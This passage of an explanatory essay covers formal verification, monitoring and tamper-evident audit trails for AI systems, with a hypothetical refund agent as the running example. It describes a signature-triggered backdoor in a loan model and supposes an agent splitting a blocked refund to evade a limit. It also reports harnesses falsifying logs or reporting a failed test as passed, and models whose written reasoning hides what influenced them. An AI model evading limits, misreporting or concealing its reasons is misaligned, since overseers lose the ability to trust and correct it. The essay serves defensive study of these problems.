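The contest has since grown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools from 11 teams, with 3,373 regular problems and 245 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second.

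The 2026 contest also introduced a more expressive language for stating properties. Unlike the old one, it can describe properties that compare two runs of the same network. For example, a bank could specify that raising an applicant's income while leaving everything else the same never lowers her credit score. That is closer to what a rejected customer would want to know than a guarantee about tiny changes to one application.

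### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers are software and can have bugs, and they sometimes contradict each other. One of the 2025 problem sets contained 50 properties that its designers knew to be false because they had hidden counterexamples in the network. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and another verifier, CORA, reported 18 as proved. The designers had warned that any such report probably meant a bug.

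Rounding causes subtler disagreements. A proof usually concerns exact numbers, but computers round them, and different hardware can round the same calculation differently. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another, so they scored the contest twice. They first required a counterexample to break the property with no margin of error when they reran it, then allowed an error of one in a million. The count of wrong answers and missing counterexamples rose from 62 to 495, mostly because of SobolBox. α,β-CROWN had none in either scoring.

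The choice of rule could change a verifier's ranking. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved. It ranked first on that set under the exact rule but last under the looser one, because counterexamples then contradicted 19 of its answers. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

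Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise the organisers adopted in 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within X, because stretching X even slightly changes the question and could allow two contradictory answers to both count as correct. If the counterexample's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark other tools wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the calculation.

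Anyone with the network can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's answer of "proved" usually gives an outsider who relies on a company's proof nothing to check. The 2025 organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that another program can check them. The outsider would then have to rely only on the checking program, which can be much simpler than a verifier. Vibecheck's success makes the need for checkable proofs more pressing, because an AI system wrote much of that verifier.

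### Randomised smoothing

Another approach gives up certainty to handle larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to turn any image classifier into one with a provable property. The new classifier, which they call a smoothed classifier, adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label.

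The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original classifier gives the label "stop sign" to a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. The smoothed classifier will then also return "stop sign" for every image within this distance of the photograph:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

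The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that the original classifier labels "stop sign" from all others. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "stop sign" side, the boundary must be 0.64 away from the photograph. An attacker who moved the photograph that distance straight towards the boundary would leave half the noisy copies on each side, and "stop sign" would no longer have a majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse.

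Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single value by up to 0.64, or to change all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel image equally by about 0.012 each, which is about three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the company has to estimate it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the formula for clean tests puts p at 99.7% or more with 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.37. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 2.0. There is also a small chance that the sample leads the company to overestimate p, which makes the radius too large. A company that certified 1,000 photographs at 95% confidence should allow for up to about 50 such mistakes, though requiring higher confidence reduces that number.

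The method needs no access to the network's parameters, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. That is modest for a safety claim, since about half the images had no such guarantee. The noise also makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original network to save computing time has no guarantee for its product.

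### What has been proved about transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. A transformer calculates how much attention to give each part of its input by multiplying quantities that both depend on that input, and straight lines fit this calculation less closely than they fit a ReLU.

The two vision transformers in the 2025 contest were tiny, with two and three layers, and their makers had replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They labelled about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The problems allowed each colour value to change by one step out of 255, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

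GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the larger of these transformers. Large networks are difficult to verify partly because of verifiers' memory requirements, according to *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes dividing a network into parts and verifying each on stated assumptions about the others.

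In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, worked out how their parameters produced the answer, and used this understanding to prove a minimum accuracy. Better explanations of how a model worked generally led to shorter proofs or tighter bounds. This suggests that understanding a network could replace some of the brute-force calculation, but nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole commercial language model.

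If a model has few possible inputs, engineers can prove that a property holds by running the model on all of them. This is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which has about 10^470 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

The sentence classifiers in the contest show what researchers can prove today about systems that process language. One of them recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the lists, and asked verifiers to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes, including some from a second classifier for medical questions, and found counterexamples in the other 647. Each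 proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers.

The designers of these problems suggest using such verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems. The refund shop could similarly screen for customers who mention an injury, though its guarantee would cover only wordings that fell inside the boxes.

Current methods cannot prove that the language model inside the refund agent will never output a request for card data or a call to pay 300 euros. The shop can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. For example, the amount check in its payment tool may be only a few lines long, and engineers could prove that it rejects every amount above 200 euros, regardless of the model's output.

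## What proofs leave open

If the shop's engineers prove that the payment tool rejects every amount above 200 euros, nobody needs to test that check again until someone changes the code. A customer could still receive 150 euros that she is not owed. Critics of formal verification often run together four limits that have different causes and different remedies:

| What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
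|---|---|---|
| The property is not what people want | A proof that small changes to a photograph never alter its label, when the label is wrong | Choosing a better property |
| The model of the world is wrong | A proof that a car can stop in time, on a road icier than the engineers assumed | Measuring and monitoring the real conditions |
| The network is too large | A language model with billions of parameters | Faster verifiers or smaller networks |
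| No procedure can answer the question for every program | Whether an arbitrary program will ever pay out more than 200 euros | Writing programs that are easy to prove things about |

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao combines several kinds of limits to reach the sweeping conclusion that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. He argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that proving no bad input exists is as hard as the logic puzzles behind the Reluplex result. But this is a worst-case claim, and verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu problem in the annual contest. He also argues that nobody can list every safety rule, which is true but doesn't stop engineers from proving that a system obeys a rule they have listed.

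### The wrong property or the wrong world

A proof of robustness shows that small changes to a picture won't change the label a classifier gives it, but that label may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. A more realistic network might mistake a snow-covered stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a verifier could prove that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the photograph. Researchers avoid this problem by verifying networks on photographs that people have already labelled, but nobody has labelled what a car's camera sees on the road.

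*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda drawn up after a conference of more than 100 participants, makes the same distinction as Kroll between two meanings of correctness. It calls them verification (the system meets its specification) and validation (the system meets people's needs). A proof can provide only verification.

A proof of the right property can also fail in practice because the world differs from the engineers' description of it. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the five numbers that describe the two aircraft. If a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft a mile from its true position, the network may give advice that is correct for the reported position but not for the true one.

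Faster verifiers would not help with either problem, although they do help with large networks.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite this theorem as evidence that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of AI.

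No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever output a refund above the limit of 200. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program M finishes. We could write a new program that runs M, discards M's output, and outputs 300 if M finishes. The new program would break the limit exactly when M finishes, so checking it against the limit would tell us whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

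The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers can write a payment tool in a way that makes such a proof easier. It also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

A neural network with fixed parameters is an especially clear exception, because it performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has 2^160 possible input combinations, or about 10^48. Trying them all would take far too long, but doing so would eventually give the right answer.

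An agent can keep calling tools, writing notes and reading them back. With unlimited time and memory, systems built this way could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to them as a class. If the shop stops its agent after 50 tool calls and limits the length of every message, the number of possible runs is finite again.

### An incompleteness result from 2026

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that AI safety verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

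Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, containing the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. He makes two main assumptions:

- The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one.
- For infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed share of all strings of that length comply with the policy. It follows that some compliant cases are extremely complex.

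His theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Suppose it could, with n equal to a million. A short program could then search through the proofs until it found such a statement and print the x it mentions. The program needs only fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It would therefore print a string that had supposedly been proved to have no program shorter than a million bits. Gregory Chaitin used the same kind of argument in 1974.

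Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns proving both that a case complies and that it is complex, and Chaitin had already shown that the second is unprovable when the complexity threshold is large. A refund verifier needs to prove only compliance. Suppose a policy limits payments to 200 euros, and a customer pastes a million random characters into her message. The case is very complex, but a verifier can certify it by checking the amount. For some policies, no fixed theory can prove compliance in every compliant case, but this follows from older results, and a case's complexity alone does not make its compliance unprovable.

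Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, so that a checker can confirm it case by case. This is good advice because it is usually much easier to prove that one refund is correct than to prove that an agent will always pay correct refunds. His corollary does not support the advice. He defines a case as certified when such a proof exists, so if the corollary were right, it would apply to attached proofs too.

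### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) uses cryptography to show a more troubling result. A dishonest company hired to train a model can build in a backdoor. If a bank uses the model to decide on loans, for example, anyone who knows a secret key can make slight changes to an application and have the model approve it.

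One method of planting a backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model checks each loan application for a valid signature hidden in small details, such as the last digits of several figures. It approves any application that contains one and otherwise behaves like a model without the backdoor. A tester could submit applications for years without triggering the backdoor, because she would have to forge a signature to do so.

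An inspector who reads the model's parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a stronger construction for certain simple networks. The trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training, and even someone with the finished network and all the training data cannot efficiently distinguish it from an honestly trained one. Both results depend on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the stronger one does not cover language models.

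A sound verifier would not certify such a model as free of backdoors, because some input triggers one. It would probably time out or return "unknown", as it might for a model of the same size without a backdoor. It would be better for the bank to train the model itself or watch someone else train it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Hard-to-detect backdoors are one reason that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, think testing is not enough for the most dangerous systems. The 17 co-authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of such systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would have three components:

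| Component | What it provides | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | How the car, other vehicles and pedestrians can move, and in what weather |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | Rules for lawful driving and for avoiding injuries |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking a rule |

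"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is level 1. Level 8 is the paper's minimum for a strong guarantee, because verifiers at that level and above can at least calculate how much they have not yet covered.

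The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn human bodies, minds and societies into symbols accurately enough. He points out that engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars but did not prove that the rover would land safely. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the current state of the world, and for a human body those are far beyond present science.

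Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He thinks, for example, that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

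Nora Ammann, one of the 17 co-authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine will not overheat. It is difficult to keep such bounds narrow enough to be useful. If a model allows for every pedestrian leaping into the road at any moment, a car that must be provably safe may never drive past a crowded pavement. One commenter on her reply, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, called the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible".

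Omohundro answers the DNA objection in the same discussion. He says the proposal assumed a list of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and that the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else. That sounds achievable and useful, but it is a much smaller claim, because the board would decide which sequences are harmless and the proof would not cover that decision.

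Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications are hard to write for general-purpose systems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would have to define harm and predict what each user would do with the advice. An easily measured substitute for harm may work only until a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications for whole systems, since engineers can define a collision even if they can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too, but this shows only that those approaches share the problem.

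Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model is far too large for present tools to verify. The proposal's supporters answer that nobody needs to verify the model, because it can produce a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple "gatekeeper" program can check the proof before the plan is carried out. Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that worked out how a network added numbers and wrote the method as a program, which his team then proved correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example.

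The gatekeeper seems well suited to tasks such as controlling a power station, where engineers can define a safe plan. It offers little for a conversation with a distressed customer, because nobody knows what theorem the model should prove about its reply. Writing assumptions down still helps accountability, whatever the task, because investigators can check them later. After a car crash, for example, they can compare the assumed braking distances with the actual ones.

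Dickson also asks how someone using an AI system over the internet could know that a proof she receives is about that system. His critics have not resolved this question.

### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme. Its goals in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

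In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI for this. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall suits formal verification because it handles digital messages, and engineers can write exact rules for which ones to let through.

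Ammann is now the director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. It also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will start with cybersecurity and run until the end of 2027. Ammann lists Dickson's question among the unsolved problems, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a company's proof concerns the system the company is selling.

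### Proving the software around the model

The refund shop can already verify its payment tool. Suppose a customer sends two requests for 150 euros on the same 150-euro order, a few milliseconds apart. Two copies of the tool both read a refund total of zero, and both pay. Testers could easily miss this fault because it depends on exact timing. A verifier can check every possible sequence of the two copies' steps, and it would reject the tool until the engineers made one copy wait for the other.

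Larger programs can be verified too. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. Researchers proved that its code meets its specification. A programme run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, then used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter. Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

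A verified kernel running beneath an AI agent could stop a compromised program from reading the customer database, even if the language model has been tricked into asking for it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Proving security properties, such as that a system cannot leak certain data, ranked ninth in importance, while better permission frameworks for agents ranked third.

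Verified software still runs on physical hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in that hardware. In memory chips, for example, a program that reads the same row over and over can change bits in neighbouring rows it has no permission to touch. The proof about the software remains correct, but it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

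### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also limit the harm a learned component does without proving anything about it. In runtime assurance, the learned component controls a machine until a monitor detects that the machine is close to a safety limit. The monitor then switches control to a much simpler backup controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a learned component drives a car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), and the backup controller can only brake. The backup takes half a second to respond, during which the car travels 7.5 metres. It then slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so braking takes another 15² / (2 × 6), or 18.75, metres. The car therefore needs about 26 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second and switches to the backup when a stationary obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will stop in time.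 This holds however badly the learned component drives, provided it cannot override the monitor or exceed the assumed speed.

The guarantee also depends on road conditions. If rain halves the braking power, the car will hit the obstacle at about 34 kilometres an hour. The monitor must detect the obstacle, too. If it relies on another neural network to detect pedestrians, the guarantee covers only the pedestrians that network detects.

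The same architecture can protect people from their own mistakes. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that predicts when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid hitting the ground. The software then takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

Runtime assurance needs a backup that works from every state in which it might take over. A car can usually stop, and the refund agent can leave a request for a person to handle. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and on Air France 447 the backup was a startled crew. A monitor can also be so cautious that the car brakes for every plastic bag, which may be safe but would put people off riding in it.

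Monitoring is useful even when developers have a guarantee, because any guarantee depends on assumptions about the world. In the self-driving example of Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check whether those assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup takes over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The sceptical commenter on Ammann's reply missed this use of monitoring. He or she liked the idea but thought it would be pointless if the developers really had a guarantee.

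### Have AI-written proofs lowered the cost?

Proofs about software have taken so much work that few companies would undertake one for a refund system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took about 20 person-years, including tool development.

AI is well suited to reducing this effort because nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof if a simpler program can check the proof. In his ARIA interview, Dalrymple argued that this makes proofs harder to cheat on than tests, since a program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong in other cases.

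Language models already seem to save much of the work of proving small programs correct. In *AutoVerus* (2024), Chenyuan Yang and colleagues reported that language models had produced correct proofs for more than 90% of 150 programming tasks, over half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to a model. The tasks were short pieces of code that came with specifications.

There is much less evidence for whole systems. Ammann writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size", and presents the idea that AI could change this as a bet. Her plan gives no figures for how much effort an AI-written proof of a real system takes, and it lists how much AI will help as an open question. A fair comparison would also include the work of writing the specification and revising the proof whenever the code changes.

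AI also makes mistakes in the specification more likely. An AI agent that writes both the specification and the proof might omit a condition, such as the one that stops a sorting program from always returning an empty list, and the proof would still pass the checker. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. Her programme is funding tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

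## Building an audit trail

If a customer complains in November about a refund request that failed in September, the shop needs records to find out what happened. Test results only measure how often the agent makes mistakes, and a proof about the payment tool only establishes that it never paid anyone more than 200 euros at once. Bryson's fifth claim is that records can show who did what, and why.

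An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone who was not there reconstruct an action, its inputs, the authority for it and the person answerable for it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that it should be tamper-evident, meaning a checker can detect later changes. They also want companies to record human decisions, such as approvals and waivers of the usual rules, alongside the technical events. Investigators now often have to piece these decisions together from tickets and emails.

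Engineers already keep logs, but they choose what to record based on what helps with debugging. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. Many companies also run monitors that check an agent's actions as it works and may stop a payment, but they don't necessarily keep a record.

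An audit trail also doesn't explain a decision, because it shows the order of events but not which one caused another. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that doesn't suit her income. A good trail would show the bank which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved them. The bank would still have to analyse the conversation and interview staff to work out why the assistant gave her that advice.

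### The record of one refund

Suppose a customer reports that a lamp arrived cracked, and the refund agent pays her back. The shop's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 8,412, 14 September 2026, 10:32:07 |
| Versions | Model, instructions and payment tool, each with its version number |
| Request | Customer 20457 writes that her lamp arrived cracked and asks for her money back |
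| Information used | Order 88213, delivered 20 August, 45 euros, and the customer's photograph |
| Policy rule | Refund policy of 1 September 2026, section 4: full refund for goods damaged in delivery |
| Proposed action | Pay 45 euros for order 88213 to the card used for the purchase |
| Checks | Order under 90 days old, sum under 200 euros, no earlier refund |
| Approval | Standing approval 12, in which the head of customer service allowed refunds up to 200 euros |
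| Result | Payment provider confirms 45 euros, with its reference number |
| Link | Hash of entry 8,411 (explained below) |

The authority for this refund comes from an earlier decision by the head of customer service, since nobody approved the refund individually. That decision has its own entry in the trail, and she must answer for the refund. The shop also has to record refusals this carefully, or the customer who complains in November will find nothing about her case.

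The proposed action and the result need separate fields because they can differ. If the model had proposed a payment of 450 euros, the payment tool would have blocked it, and a list of completed payments would not show the attempt. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype described below, separates proposed actions from results for the same reason.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, the shop has to record the date of the refund policy.

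The trail also has to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy check, rewrites the email and tries again. Similarly, if the payment tool rejects a refund of 250 euros, the refund agent might pay 150 and then 100. Each payment looks acceptable on its own, and only the rejected attempt suggests that the agent was evading the limit.

When a person approves an individual action, the record should show exactly what she approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server has no such approval, so the click doesn't count.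 The agent's own interface recorded the click, and the user may have thought she was confirming something else. Even an approval that met the policy would not show what she understood when she gave it.

Draft standards can omit important details of an agent's actions. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A refund log that met this minimum could show that the agent paid a refund, but not how much or to whom.

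### Chaining the entries

An employee with access to the database could change the lamp refund from 45 euros to 35 and leave no trace. Engineers make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length number called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while even a tiny change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows how to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

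In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, so every hash depends on everything earlier in the log. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the refund in euros, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0. If entry 1's hash is 40 and entry 2 records a refund of €150, the calculation for entry 2 is 40 × 10 + 150 = 550, which leaves a remainder of 65.

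| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 65 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 110 | 81 | 110 | 51 |
| 4 | 60 | 94 | 60 | 85 |

Suppose an employee overpaid a friend by 100 euros and changes entry 2 from 150 to 50 to hide it. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 62, but the log still has 65. If the employee replaces the 65 with 62, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its stored hash of 81 was based on the 65. To remove every mismatch, he has to recalculate every later hash too. The last hash is then 85 instead of 94, and anyone who kept a copy of the 94 can show that someone has altered the log.

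(The toy rule is far too weak for real use. Changing 150 to 53 would leave the hash at 65.)

### One record among a million

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the shop has four records, A, B, C and D. It hashes each record, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes the two results together to get a single hash, called the root.

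To prove that C is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor record C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. She hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and combines that with the joint hash of A and B. If the final hash matches a root she already has from a source she trusts, she knows that C is one of the original four records without having read A, B or D.

Each doubling of the records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so four records require two extra hashes and eight require three. Twenty doublings make 1,048,576, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, can prove that one record among a million is included. The shop's 20,000 refunds a year would need 15. The shop could send each customer her own record with these hashes as a receipt, and she could use it later to prove that the record was included, even if the shop had deleted its copy.

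### Lodging a hash with an outsider

A hash chain does little to stop a company from rewriting its own records, because a computer can recalculate a chain of a million entries in seconds. The shop should regularly give its latest hash or root to someone it does not control. Emailing it to its outside accountant every evening would be enough. An employee could still alter the record of a refund undetected until the next email goes out.

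Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that combines these parts. It groups an agent's events into batches, usually of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and links each batch's root to the one before. It then publishes the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They concede that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the parties to a dispute have agreed in advance on someone to hold the hashes.

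The prototype was tested by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone missed edits to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the Merkle trees caught those edits. Only the published roots exposed a company that showed different people different versions of its log, each internally consistent. These results mainly confirm that the mathematics works as designed, since the tests used the kinds of tampering the prototype was built to catch.

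The prototype also makes records easier to search. In one simulated incident, investigators needed the entry in which a safety rule had assessed a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the prototype's structured fields returned only the correct entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the incident and the questions, so real investigators may see a smaller difference.

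### What the agent's software leaves out

None of this protects against entries that were false or missing from the start. An agent's harness, the software that runs it, calls tools for the model and usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hearsay* that a log written only by the harness is not independent evidence of what the harness did. They modified one harness to keep a hash chain and to falsify its records while it ran, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified correctly in all 28 runs. Falsified transcripts also turned up in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

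A record can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the message and records neither the message nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, in logs that otherwise looked complete. They also used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second model, from another company, reached the same conclusion.

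Careful reading does not dependably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and tested three language models. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

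A second record, written outside the harness's control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged every message between the harness and the model, and every program the harness started, then looked for events that appeared in only this record or only the harness's own log. With rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also exposed a harness that reported to the model that a failed test had passed, because the operating system had recorded the failure. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to apply to agents that work for days.

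The shop already has a second record of refunds in its payment provider's statement. If the statement lists 1,667 refunds for a month and the agent's log lists 1,666, the shop knows that an entry is missing from the log. The statement would not reveal a missing refusal, because refusals move no money. To detect those, the shop also needs an independent list of incoming requests, perhaps from its email server.

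Zhao proves that an auditor needs some such record. Suppose the shop claims that every refund in March had approval. In one possible history, the agent paid 1,600 refunds, all approved. In another, it also paid one unapproved refund and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees nothing else can't confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are identical too. She can still disprove the claim by finding one authenticated refund that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

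Records can also go missing by accident. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a log that kept every event in order during sequential tests. It lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Making each program wait its turn stopped the losses in every repetition, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. A hash chain may not reveal such a loss, because the chain still verifies if an entry vanishes before the next one includes its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by sending all events through a single writer.

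### What the model wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not accurately record why they acted. The refund agent might write, as a clerk would in a case file, that the photograph shows a crack, that section 4 therefore applies, and that it will pay 45 euros.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often switched to (A) even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic found in 2025 that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint included in a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.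 Newer models may do better or worse, but a company that relies on a model's reasoning as an explanation has to show that the reasoning is accurate.

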